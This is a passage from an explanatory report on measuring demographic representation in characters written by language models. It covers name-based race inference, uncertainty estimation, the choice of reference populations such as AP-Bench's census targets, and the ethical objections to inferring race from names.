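Suppose 15% of a model's characters are called Maria. Among Florida's voters, 72% of people with that name are Hispanic, while the earlier estimate for the six Southern states was 52%. Maria adds 10.8 percentage points to the estimated Hispanic share of characters with the Florida table and 7.8 with the other, a difference of 3 points. If the same 15% of characters were split evenly among 150 names, and the tables differed by 20 points in a random direction for each name, the difference would typically be about a quarter of a point.

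In general, if name i makes up a share wᵢ of the characters and the table's probability for it is off by eᵢ, the error in the group's share is Σ wᵢeᵢ. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(Σ wᵢ²)

For a large cast, Σ wᵢ² is the collision probability, so the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of names. If σ is 10 points, the error is about 2.7 points with an effective number of 14 and would be about 0.3 points with 1,000.

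The number of stories does not appear in this formula. An auditor can estimate the share of characters called Maria to within about 0.7 points from 10,000 characters, and to within 0.07 from a million. But the extra stories don't show how real people called Maria identify, so the 3-point difference between the tables remains.

### Resampling prompts and names

The usual confidence interval treats every character as an independent observation, which makes it far too narrow when characters come in clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test for language models with several questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for the clusters.

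Stories cluster by prompt. Adapting Miller's formula to n prompts with K stories each, and one character per story, gives

standard error² = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts ÷ K) ÷ n

Suppose a group's share has a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts, and the name probabilities within a prompt have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 1.0 point with 100 prompts and 1,000 stories for each, but 0.3 points with 1,000 prompts and 100 stories for each. Both designs use 100,000 stories, so an auditor who treated all the stories as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.09 points in both cases.

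An auditor can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses it on outputs clustered by prompt, with 100 prompts and 100 outputs for each. Each of its 2,000 resamples consists of 100 prompts drawn at random with replacement, along with all of their outputs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a function that resamples whole clusters in this way.

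Stories cluster by name as well, so an audit should resample both:

1. Draw as many prompts as the audit has, with replacement, and note how often each comes up.
2. Do the same with the list of different names.
3. Weight each character by the count for its prompt times the count for its name, and recalculate the group's share or the gap between roles.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

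Resampling names instead of characters can produce a much larger standard error. If 100,000 characters share 14 equally common names, two of them 72% Hispanic and the other twelve 5% Hispanic, the estimated Hispanic share is 14.6%. Its standard error is 0.07 points if the characters are treated as independent and 6.3 points if the names are. The larger figure applies to claims about how the model names characters in general. For a claim about these particular names, the main uncertainty is in the ethnicity probabilities assigned to them.

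Resampling names cannot detect an error that affects all of them in the same direction, such as one caused by Florida's base rates, so the auditor should also repeat the calculation with a second table. Resampling is unreliable when a model uses only a few distinct names. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard interval formulas fail for small clustered samples, even after the usual correction for clusters.

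An auditor can check how much a result depends on the most common names by leaving them out one at a time. The five most common Hispanic names in the audit by Shieh and colleagues appear 26,828 times in subordinate roles and 2,428 times in dominant ones, a ratio of 11. Maria accounts for most of both counts. Without that name, the counts fall to 6,722 and 170, so the skew toward subordinate roles remains, but the ratio rises to 40.

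### Names that no table covers

The tables covered nearly every character in the 2023 stories, but newer models often use names like Elara, which a table may omit or may list with probabilities based on very few people. If a table has 25 people with a name and 20% of them are Black, the standard error of that probability is 8 points. If the name is as common as Elara is in the English stories, this adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the estimated Black share of all characters. Very small counts can also make a probability look much more certain than it is. Shieh and colleagues' data list Amia as 100% Middle Eastern or North African, presumably because hardly anyone in the Wikipedia dataset has the name. Only one character was called Amia, so this had no meaningful effect on their results.

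If no table covers a name, the auditor can drop the characters who have it, give them the population average, or use a classifier that guesses race and ethnicity from spelling. Suppose 200 of a cast's 1,000 characters have such a name. The other 800 have an average 8% probability of being Black, based on their names, and the reference share is the 12.1% in the 2020 Census table.

| Treatment of the 200 | Estimated Black share | Representation ratio |
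|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 8.0% | 0.66 |
| Give them the population average | 8.8% | 0.73 |
| Guess from spelling: 2% Black | 6.8% | 0.56 |
| Guess from spelling: 30% Black | 12.4% | 1.02 |

Dropping the characters amounts to assuming they have the same racial make-up as the rest of the cast. Assigning them the population average moves every group's representation ratio towards 1, so a model appears more representative the more names it invents. Guessing race from the spelling can move the result in either direction, and all 200 characters get the same error because they share a name. If no real person has that name, nobody can check the guess against self-reports.

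When a claim is about real people with the same names, it is better to report these characters separately and give the range of possible results, here 6.4% to 26.4%. A survey can support a claim about readers, and it takes little effort when one name accounts for most of the gap.

### How banning common names changes an audit

Developers and users who dislike the repetition may tell a model to avoid the names it uses most. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this by giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid. The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, but the models began repeating other names. Gemma 3 27B switched from Tiber to Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B began naming its characters far more often, and used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times in about 200 stories.

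The researchers also checked how many characters had first names that appear in official registers of real people. They used US Social Security records from 1880 to 2008, national lists for Spain and France, and a list of Berlin newborns from 2023.

| Language | No instruction | 20 most common names banned | Overused names rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.7% |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
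| French | 75.7% | 41.3% | 68.6% |
| German | 42.7% | 8.7% | 41.9% |

The registers differ in coverage, so only comparisons within a language are meaningful. The last column shows a method the researchers developed, in which the model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program rejects sets containing names the model has already used too often. This method kept many more registered names than the ban did and reduced the collision probability to 0.4%. The probability is higher for first names alone, at 1.0%, because many of the full names share a first name, such as Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne.

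A ban can change a measured skew even if the model's treatment of race stays the same. Suppose that, with and without the ban, the registered names in the English stories have an average 5% probability of being Black, and the auditor gives all other names the population average of 12.1%. The estimated Black share is 8.4% without the ban and 10.7% with it, and the representation ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.88. The apparent improvement comes entirely from names the auditor knows nothing about. If the auditor drops those names instead, the estimate remains 5%, but with the ban it describes only a fifth of the characters. Any comparison of models or model versions should therefore report the share of characters whose names the table covers.

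### Prompt wording and sampling settings

The names also depend on how the auditor prompts the model. Qwen 3.5 9B's effective number of names was 7 when it received the five story elements as words and 71 when it received the same kind of elements as pictures. Picture prompts reduced repetition in four of the five model families that Mozo Quesada and colleagues could compare. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

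Research on other kinds of bias has found similar sensitivity. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) compared the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations of prompts about women and men. It varied settings including temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. For short continuations, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which gender's prompts led to more toxic text.

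A model that names a student Sarah in 40% of stories, Maria in 30% and something else in the rest will write Sarah every time if the temperature is set to zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being studied. Auditors should use the settings that ordinary users get.

More recent work suggests that wording affects the size of a bias more than its direction. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put five equivalent wordings of a question to eight models, and 17.1% of their choices changed at least once. Some of this was randomness. On a matched subset, three different wordings changed 10.5% of choices on average, while asking the identical question three times changed 6.3%. Each model's bias scores moved by 5 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large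 Language Models* (2026), which studies bias towards politicians, countries and companies, also found that the patterns generally persisted when the prompt changed, though their strength varied.

Changing the structure of a question can affect a model's answers more than rephrasing it. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues asked models about one group at a time and then made them choose between two (*To Compare, or Not to Compare*, 2026). When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement, Llama 3.1 70B almost always chose the man, with a gap of 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the questions covered each gender separately, the gap was 0.22. Prompts that include both a star student and a struggling one may similarly bring out differences that prompts with a single character do not.

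*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented workers in 41 occupations, collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from most of its models but used a single prompt template. The paper acknowledges that wording can substantially affect representation. Measuring that effect requires several paraphrases of the prompt, even if that means collecting fewer profiles from each.

Paraphrasing prompts can also reveal whether a model does well only on a familiar test. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated places on qualities such as how intelligent their residents are, and GPT-6 Luna had a bias score close to zero. The researchers suspected that this result might hold only for the test's exact wording, but they found no sign of that in four variants. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), however, found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention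 to testing and gender. Story prompts that resemble a bias test could therefore produce different characters from those an ordinary user would get.

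## Compared with what: the reference distribution

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues asked six language models to create "a CEO in the United States" 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so the models over-represented women by either figure, but the size of the over-representation depends on which figure is used. For a model that wrote only women, the representation ratio is 3.0 against chief executives and 2.0 against residents.

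For other jobs, the choice of reference can reverse the result, and the model's stories can't be used to determine which reference is right. Suppose 80% of the nurses in those stories are women. Women are then overrepresented relative to the population but underrepresented relative to the nursing workforce, which is 87.9% women in the US, according to federal figures that Shieh and colleagues reproduce.

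### The candidates

Most audits compare model outputs with the resident population. Shieh and colleagues used US Census figures, and *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) takes its benchmarks from the census and national surveys. Audits outside the US can use local categories. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compares the castes mentioned in stories about rituals such as weddings with census shares in four Indian states. Over-representation by caste ranged from 23 percentage points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

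A narrower reference is the demographic makeup of the people who actually fill the role. *Generating the Modal Worker* uses federal workforce statistics as a description, not an ideal. Because it covers many occupations, it can distinguish a model that exaggerates each job's imbalance from one that favours the same group in every job.

For classroom stories, the matching reference group is schoolchildren. Shieh and colleagues list pupils' racial make-up but do not use it in their ratios. In 2021, 45.3% of US public school pupils were White and 28.5% were Hispanic, compared with 58.9% and 19.1% of the whole population in 2022. Using pupils as the reference raises the median White ratio in the classroom stories from 1.25 to about 1.6 and lowers the Hispanic ratio from 0.58 to 0.39.

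An auditor could also expect equal shares for every group. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), Nizam and Davis let users of image generators choose this target or one halfway between equal shares and an estimate of the real distribution. With five groups, the halfway target for a group that makes up 60% of the population is 40%.

Comparing a model's stories with published fiction would show whether its casts are more skewed than those of human writers. Existing comparisons mostly concern other features. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) finds that generated characters are more often stylised than characters in human-written stories, and more likely to reach a definite conclusion. Hamilton and Mimno found the name Elias far more often in models' stories than in novels. They report that such names are also rare in pre-training data but do occur in the preference data used in later training. A comparison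 with fiction can therefore help locate the source of a skew. It is weaker as a standard of fairness, because a model could match fiction by leaving out the same people that novelists have left out.

The reference can also be the model's own output. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses faces generated from a neutral prompt as the reference for faces generated from prompts that name an emotion. This isolates the effect of the emotion, but it doesn't show whether the neutral faces are already skewed.

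Finally, an auditor can report how many groups appear, or how evenly the characters are spread among them, without setting a target. These figures can show that a model keeps writing the same kind of character, but not that any particular group's share is too low.

### Turning a statistic into a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that an accurate statistic is not automatically a standard that a model should meet. Someone has to justify using it as one. Zheng and colleagues divide that justification into four decisions, which they call commitments, and apply them in their own benchmark, AP-Bench.

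| Decision | What the auditor has to settle | Choice in AP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the audit assesses, for what use, and what it counts | How often each group appears as the main character in repeated outputs about the present-day world |
| Admissible population | Whose representation counts, and why | Residents of the place named in the prompt |
| Allocation | How to divide weight among those people | Equal weight for every resident |
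| Numbers | Which source and categories supply the shares | Mainly censuses and national surveys, with country-specific categories where possible |

The second decision excludes the workforce as the reference distribution. A model given a prompt about a chief executive in the United States has to invent a member of American society, and residents belong to that society whatever their jobs. Zheng and colleagues therefore hold that treating some residents' identities as incompatible with the role requires a justification. Who currently holds the job depends on schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and workforce statistics do not show which of these influences a story should reproduce. The researchers would accept those statistics for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical one.

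Choosing residents does not yet determine any group's share. If every resident has the same weight w, a group with Nₐ members out of N residents gets

wNₐ ÷ wN = Nₐ ÷ N

which is its share of the population. The target is therefore the same for nurses, engineers and chief executives.

A reference distribution that gave every group the same share would weight individuals very differently. AP-Bench's US source has eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5%. Non-Hispanic White people are 57.84% of the population and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are 0.19%, so one person in the smaller group would count about 300 times as much as one in the larger. The shares would also depend on how the source divides people into categories. Splitting Asian people into two categories would raise their combined share from 12.5% to 22.2% with no change in the population.

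Even when the target is justified, treating a gap between target and output as evidence of unfairness requires two further premises, which Zheng and colleagues call a bridge. The first is that a cast's composition is unfair to the extent that the model's long-run output differs from the best-justified target. The second is that the calculated score is close to that difference. The second is hard to establish because the auditor has only a sample of outputs, uses census data to represent a society, and has not examined every alternative target. Generating more stories helps only with the sampling problem. The researchers do not claim to have solved the other two, so they report divergence from a stated target rather than a verdict on fairness.

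### The divergence measure and the AP-Bench results

AP-Bench measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the output shares q with the target shares P by way of their average, m = (q + P) ÷ 2:

JSD(q, P) = ½ Σ qₐ log₂(qₐ ÷ mₐ) + ½ Σ Pₐ log₂(Pₐ ÷ mₐ)

The sums run over the groups, and a group adds nothing to a sum in which its share is zero. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no group in common. Here are the values for the chief executives at both ends of the reported range.

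| Women among generated chief executives | Against actual chief executives (33.0%) | Against residents (49.8%) | Against equal shares (50.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In an audit of omission, the divergence shows how large a gap is but not which group is missing, and it barely changes when the missing group is small. If a model leaves out a group that makes up 1.3% of the population and is otherwise accurate, the divergence is only about 0.007, even though the group's representation ratio is zero. An auditor should therefore also report each group's ratio.

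AP-Bench contains 51,840 outputs. Six models each wrote about six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) in 12 places, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and China. Half of the prompts leave demographics open, and half require the model to state them. The main scores come from the prompts that require demographics and average the results for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

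Against the population target, these scores range from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Sampling error cannot explain them, because a model that matched the target exactly would almost always score below about 0.033. But sexual orientation raises the average considerably. Its divergences range from 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.380 to 0.599 for race and 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. About 95% of people in the reference surveys are heterosexual, so Claude Sonnet 5's score of 0.933 means almost none of its characters were heterosexual. This may reflect how models respond when required to state sexual orientation more than how they write ordinary stories.

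Zheng and colleagues then scored the same outputs against equal shares instead of population shares. The models' overall scores fell only to between 0.462 and 0.558, because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. For individual combinations of place, role, format and attribute, the score changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. For race alone, the average change was smaller, at 0.135 to 0.217.

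They also used workforce figures as the reference for the gender of characters in the US stories whose prompts left demographics open. An all-female set of nurses was much closer to this reference than to the previous one, and an all-female set of engineers was much further from it. The choice of reference can therefore change an audit's conclusions about the same stories, even if its measurements contain no errors.

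### Objections to the population target

A story might represent residents, but an auditor might prefer citizens, the intended readers, the product's users or everyone who speaks the language. Zheng and colleagues accept that each could be right for a different purpose, and they ask the auditor to state the purpose so that others can dispute it. An auditor could still pick a purpose that favours a particular result.

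A second difficulty is that history has shaped population shares too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that borders, migration and official counting have affected who counts as a resident, just as discrimination has affected who becomes a chief executive. They answer that people belong to a society without having to attain a job in it. This distinction is reasonable for a story about an unspecified doctor, but less persuasive for a lesson about what the medical profession looks like today, which readers might expect to reflect the actual workforce.

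Others may think that proportional representation is not enough. Shieh and colleagues call the Census a "lower standard" and note that a policy of over-representing under-served groups would have to exceed it. Zheng and colleagues do not oppose such a policy, but calling for more representation does not set a numerical target. An auditor would have to name the groups, decide how much to add and why, and say whose shares should shrink. Small size alone would not identify the groups, since a small group can be privileged and a large one excluded.

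A cast can also match the population and still give every member of a minority a demeaning role. Zheng and colleagues accept this limitation, because AP-Bench measures only who appears. The subordination ratio measures part of what AP-Bench leaves out and needs no population figures, but treating 1 as neutral assumes that a group should have the same share of subordinate and dominant roles.

### The same categories and the same table

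When an auditor infers race from names, the reference has to use the same categories as the outputs. Shieh and colleagues compare the American Indian or Alaska Native share of characters with a Census figure of 1.3%. That figure includes people who are also Hispanic, while the Florida voter table puts each person in a single group. The 2020 Census figure in AP-Bench, which excludes Hispanic people, is 0.68%. Using that reference for the same stories would raise the group's median ratios from 0.26–0.29 to about 0.50–0.55.

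Workforce statistics can mislead in the same way. In the figures that Shieh and colleagues list for all occupations, the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic shares add up to 114.8%, because Hispanic workers also appear under a race. The White share of the workforce, 77.0%, therefore includes many Hispanic people, whom the name table does not count as White. This makes it misleading to compare that share with the median model's, even though the two look almost identical (about 79% of the model's workplace characters were White).

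Even when the categories match, the comparison can mislead if the name probabilities and the reference shares come from different populations. The earlier random draw from Florida's voters showed that this mismatch can produce a shortfall with no model involved. If names were drawn at random from the mortgage applicants and scored with the applicants' own table, dividing the resulting shares by the Census shares would give ratios of 1.39 for White people and 0.31 for Black people.

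The remedy is to pass the names of a reference population through the same table:

reference share of group r = Σ f(n) × P(r | n)

Here f(n) is the share of the reference population with name n, and P(r | n) is the same probability the auditor uses for the characters. Any error that affects the outputs and the reference equally then cancels out when the two match.

In the earlier two-name example, the population is 20% Black, and name B is much more common among Black people than among White people. Suppose the auditor's table comes from another population that is only 10% Black, but in which each group uses the two names at the same rates. That table gives a 5.5% probability of being Black for name A and 52.6% for name B. Applying it to the names in the original population gives a reference share of 12.1% Black, instead of 20%.

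| True Black share of cast | True ratio | Measured share | Ratio to Census share (20%) | Ratio to same-table share (12.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.9% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 12.1% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 16.4% | 0.82 | 1.35 |

Compared with the Census, a cast with twice the expected number of Black characters appears to have too few. The same-table reference puts every cast's ratio on the correct side of 1 but still understates how far each cast departs from the population. The Census comparison is exactly right for the second cast only because two errors cancel out.

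For a US audit, the 2020 Census first-name tables supply f(n). If the auditor also takes the name probabilities from those tables, the formula returns the racial make-up of the people in the tables, so the mismatch disappears. In the audit by Shieh and colleagues, the Middle Eastern or North African results already avoid the mismatch because both sides of the ratio come from the Wikipedia data.

Inferring race from names also widens the choice of references, because the reference population needs names but no recorded race. An auditor could use a register of lawyers, a list of babies born in the same years as a story's pupils, or the characters in a collection of recent novels. The auditor has to treat the reference names and the model's names alike. For example, if the model's characters have only first names, the auditor should use only first names for the lawyers too. Names missing from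 the data used to infer race also need the same handling in both lists.

Using the same table for the model's outputs and the reference population does not remove errors for names that are much more common in the outputs. If the Florida table overstates how many people called Liz are Hispanic, that error raises the estimated Hispanic share more for a model that uses the name unusually often than for a list of real Americans.

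### Stated attributes or names

AP-Bench relies only on stated attributes, so voter-file base rates do not affect its results. It can also use each country's census categories, such as Brazil's *parda* (mixed or brown), and measure religion, which US name tables do not cover.

The drawback is that open-ended prompts yield little data. For the typical combination of place, role and format, no output had a usable racial label, and the highest share for any combination was 30%. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that their main results do not describe what models write spontaneously.

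Asking for attributes also changes which characters a model writes. In a separate experiment with three roles in four places, 79% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters were women when the prompt left gender open, 48% when it asked only for gender, and 67% when it also asked for race, religion and sexual orientation. For Qwen3.7-Max, the figures were 57%, 79% and 86%, so the direction of the effect differed between the two models.

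Stated labels can also be hard to compare with a census. In the main data, 28.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's outputs stated a race or ethnicity that did not fit the national categories. Zheng and colleagues kept only combinations where every model had at least 20 usable labels, which left 28 of 60 for race and only four of 12 for the United States. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of target matters than that any one model misrepresents race in American stories.

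An auditor can use the names in ordinary stories that AP-Bench cannot score for race, but inferring race from names reintroduces all the uncertainties of the Census table. One of AP-Bench's open-ended prompts asks for a named character, and the six models wrote 1,080 such characters for the United States. An auditor could score those names with the Census table and compare them with the names of American adults.

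## Ethical and legal objections, and the replies

Name-based inference may be objectionable even when the auditor has a suitable table and a defensible reference. Its critics mostly have real people in mind, so an auditor needs to check whether each objection also applies to invented people. Gautam and colleagues accept research into what a language model associates with a name, but reject results about real people's identities that rest only on their names. They call attaching demographic characteristics to imaginary people "marginally acceptable". They argue that it does not compromise anyone's autonomy or dignity, but that it reinforces crude ideas about what names reveal.

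Lockhart and colleagues are more permissive. They recommend that researchers refuse to infer demographics when it isn't justified, use name-based inference for questions about how others classify people, fit the method to a specific population, apply it only to groups it identifies accurately, and report only aggregates checked against that population. Which of these five principles applies depends on the data and the research question.

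### Inferring race without consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. People should have a say in how others classify them by race.
2. Name-based inference classifies them without asking.
3. It therefore wrongs them, even if the guess is right and nobody acts on it.

Lockhart and colleagues connect this argument with respect for persons, a principle of the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of research ethics. Some people care deeply that others recognise their race, while others have passed as members of another group to gain an education or freedoms they would otherwise have been denied. The researchers also cite evidence that people find misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person, though this may not carry over to race.

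Defenders reply that an analyst who only adds up probabilities labels no one. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes LinkedIn's elaborate attempt to measure bias without labeling individuals. LinkedIn wants to test whether its AI systems treat racial groups equally, but only about 6% of its US members have reported their race, and they are not a random sample. It therefore combines their answers with BISG probabilities for other members.

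LinkedIn recalculates members' race probabilities for each test and never writes them to disk. The team running the test and the team whose AI system is being tested exchange only encrypted data. They use secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without seeing each other's inputs, so neither team can connect a member's identity with race probabilities and test results. Differential privacy adds controlled random noise, which makes it hard to work out an individual's survey answer by comparing several tests. LinkedIn keeps only group totals, and members can opt out.

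The designers rejected an earlier version that would have protected privacy by storing a noisy copy of each survey answer. The noise worked by making some answers false, and the designers did not want to keep a table that listed the wrong race for some members.

These safeguards weaken the second premise but do not remove it. The system still calculates, if only briefly, how likely each member is to be Black, and it includes members unless they object. Critics disagree about whether this is acceptable. Lockhart and colleagues allow aggregate estimates if a survey of the same population shows how biased those estimates are. Gautam and colleagues insist on asking the people concerned, even for a group total.

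The privacy objection doesn't apply to fictional characters, but it does apply to the real people whose data the audit uses. Florida's voters stated their race when they registered to vote, not to help test language models. If only one person has a given name, the table entry for that name discloses that person's race. The Census tables largely avoid such disclosures because they omit rare names and include added noise.

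Real people can also appear in the outputs, and an auditor should separate them from the fictional characters before looking up any names. Some of the reference lists suggested earlier raise the same concern. An auditor who compares a model's fictional lawyers with a register of actual lawyers is inferring the race of thousands of real people, and should at least keep only the totals.

### Errors that fall on marginalised groups

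Names identify some groups much less reliably than others, and many of the people the tools misrecognise most often, such as Black and Middle Eastern or North African people, already face discrimination. Misrecognition can harm people directly by denying how they identify. It can also distort research, as in the name-based studies of academia that, according to Gautam and colleagues, systematically discount Black researchers' contributions. If these claims hold, the method most harms the people a fairness audit is meant to help. Gautam and colleagues do not accept that harm as collateral damage, "even (and especially!)" when the stated aim is fairness.

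The best reply is that failing to measure also does harm, often to the same people. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a case from Scotland, where poor ethnicity data in health records hid the fact that White Gypsy/Travellers had a 68% higher risk from COVID-19. The example shows why group data matter, but it also supports the objection, because the records included ethnicity and the data were still poor. Bad measurement can hide a disparity just as no measurement can, and it may be worse if it reassures officials. The reply therefore works only for groups that the method can detect.

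One response is to study only groups that can be identified reliably from names. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of Peng and colleagues, who compared how academic journals treated authors with East Asian and British-origin names. They did not try to distinguish Black authors from White ones, which is hard to do from names. This makes the findings more reliable but leaves questions about Black Americans unanswered.

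Fictional characters are not harmed when their race or ethnicity is misclassified, but these errors can cause an audit to miss improvements. Name-based scores barely change when a developer adds American Indian characters with ordinary names, so a developer who relies on the scores has no reason to keep those characters.

### Treating names as racial evidence

Another objection is that racial categories are social and change over time, yet a name–race table presents them as fixed facts that a name can reveal. When researchers and companies use such tables routinely, people may come to see the categories as natural, so an audit of racial bias could strengthen the assumptions behind the bias.

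There is good evidence that the categories are unstable. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues report that 23% of people in both the "Caribbean" and "African" groups changed category between the UK censuses of 1991 and 2001, while identification as White remained stable. They also give an example of how treating race as biological can cause harm. Doctors used to apply a racial correction when estimating kidney function, which made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were and led to undertreatment. A formula without race replaced it in 2021.

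Different ways of measuring race can also lead to entirely different conclusions, a point for which Gautam and colleagues cite two critiques of racial categories in algorithmic fairness, by Benthall and Haynes (2019) and Hanna and colleagues (2020). Audits of stories have the same problem, as shown by the gap between how voters named Jamal reported their race and how readers perceived the name.

Defenders of name-based inference can accept that race is socially constructed and still need racial categories, because people discriminate by race. Lockhart and colleagues consider the method appropriate when a study is about how others classify people. Peng and colleagues' study meets this condition because the discrimination it investigates would depend on the ethnicity that editors and reviewers infer from a name. An audit of how readers perceive characters can also meet it, if the probabilities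 linking names to race or ethnicity come from readers' judgments.

Gautam and colleagues take a rule from Weitman (1981), who argued that names are evidence about the people who give them, not the people who bear them. The rule further supports audits of generated stories, because the model names the characters and is also what the auditor wants to study. By this standard, inferring something about a model from the name Maria is more defensible than inferring something about a scientist called Maria. Weitman also limited such inferences to groups of name-givers, such as social classes or generations. It's unclear how that limit applies to a single model that learned to name characters from text by millions of people.

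The objection regains its force if a developer treats an audit score as a target. Gautam and colleagues distinguish between describing the associations a model has and prescribing the ones it should have. Suppose a model's characters have an average 6% probability of being Black, and the developer wants to reach the 12.1% in the 2020 Census table. Renaming about 9% of the characters would be enough if the new names were 73.4% Black in the table, as Jamal is:

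0.91 × 6% + 0.09 × 73.4% ≈ 12.1%

The developer could instead make 9% of the characters Black but call them Joshua and Kayla, and the score would barely change. The score therefore rewards models for giving Black characters distinctively Black names. Since readers tend to associate such names with less education and income, a model that meets the target this way could also convey a class stereotype.

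Developers of inference tools can at least show users the uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools report two kinds of unknown: names with too little data, and names with plenty of data but a mixed set of bearers. Elara would probably be the first kind and Joy the second.

### US categories and the groups they hide

Most name tables for the United States use categories close to the minimum set that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prescribes for federal data. These categories combine groups with very different histories, and some make little sense in other countries. An audit that uses them can hide differences within a category and misdescribe characters from those countries.

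Kader, Ðoàn and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAL*, argue that the 1997 version of the federal standard erases communities from data and affects how governments allocate resources. The team held focus groups with 81 participants, many of whom found it hard to reduce their identity to a single answer. It also helped a New York hospital system write a more detailed question, cutting the list of answers from 67 groups to 39 so that it would fit on one screen. The hospital system can still combine these groups into the federal categories when it reports its data.

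In March 2024, OMB revised its standard for race and ethnicity data to combine race and Hispanic origin in one question and add a Middle Eastern or North African category. Agencies were to have until 2029 to adopt it. The 2020 Census predates the revision, so auditors can't get the new category from its name tables, whatever happens to the revised standard.

A defender can reply that the problem is the choice of categories, which an auditor can change. Lockhart and colleagues describe a model built for Indramayu, a regency in Indonesia where parents choose among Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names. That choice strongly signals how religious a family is, so the model works well locally but would not work in many other places. Local categories would also suit the Lagos story, but finer categories need more data, and neighbouring groups often share names.

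Avoiding racial categories can create similar problems. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues explain that Dutch health researchers have long used country of birth as a substitute. This method misses the grandchildren of immigrants, because they and their parents were born in the Netherlands. A now-abandoned official classification counted people with Japanese and Indonesian backgrounds as Western, but Afrikaners of Dutch descent as non-Western.

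This objection applies fully to invented people. The auditor chooses the categories, and a poor choice can hide a group in stories as it can in hospital records.

### Audit tools that others can misuse

A program that infers race from a name works on any list of names, including one held by a landlord or a police force. Releasing such a program for an audit may therefore help people who would use it to exclude or persecute a group. Gautam and colleagues warn that name-based classification can threaten the safety of persecuted ethnic and religious groups. They also show that such data can remain in use for years. In 2012, Vogel and Jurafsky published gender labels for people who had written papers on language processing, and other researchers still used the labels in 2020 and 2023. The data misgender some of these people and list them under names they no longer use.

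Auditors who infer US racial categories from names can reply that they add little to the danger of misuse, because the Census Bureau publishes name tables and many language models will infer race from a name when asked. This reply is much weaker in countries where no such tool exists. A method like ℓBISG could produce a country's first usable table of names by religious sect, and misuse of that table could do far more harm than a skewed set of stories.

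A tool that classifies characters by name would also work on real people, so it makes no difference that the auditor wants to classify only characters. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that developers of such tools could report only aggregate statistics for a list of names. An auditor could likewise publish group totals and how often each name appears, but keep the classifier private. Keeping it private makes the audit harder to check, unless the auditor can use tables that are already public, such as those from the Census.

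### When to refuse

Because of these risks, some critics conclude that researchers often should not infer race from names at all. Lockhart and colleagues observe that scholars rarely infer sexuality, disability or class from names, though that information might also be useful. They think researchers often infer gender and race because many wrongly believe that doing so is theoretically justified, effective and ethically unproblematic.

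Some researchers who evaluate these tools have changed their position. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agreed that asking people their gender is ethically preferable, but called automated inference "unavoidable" in large historical studies. A year later, they and two colleagues concluded that studies of publications can be gender-inclusive only if they don't use names or photographs as proxies for gender. Others still justify inference by the size of the datasets. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers gender and origin from authors' names to produce group-level indicators, but acknowledges that this does not recover self-identified ethnicity.

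An auditor can't ask fictional characters their race or ethnicity, so one who refuses to infer it from names must rely on other evidence, which is sometimes enough. Counting names is sufficient to show that models cast Maria and Juan mostly as struggling students, and a survey can establish how readers perceive those names. Gautam and colleagues accept that questions about language systems make it necessary to process names. But without inferring race or ethnicity from names, an auditor may have almost no evidence of how often each group appears in ordinary stories.

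### How US law treats inferred race

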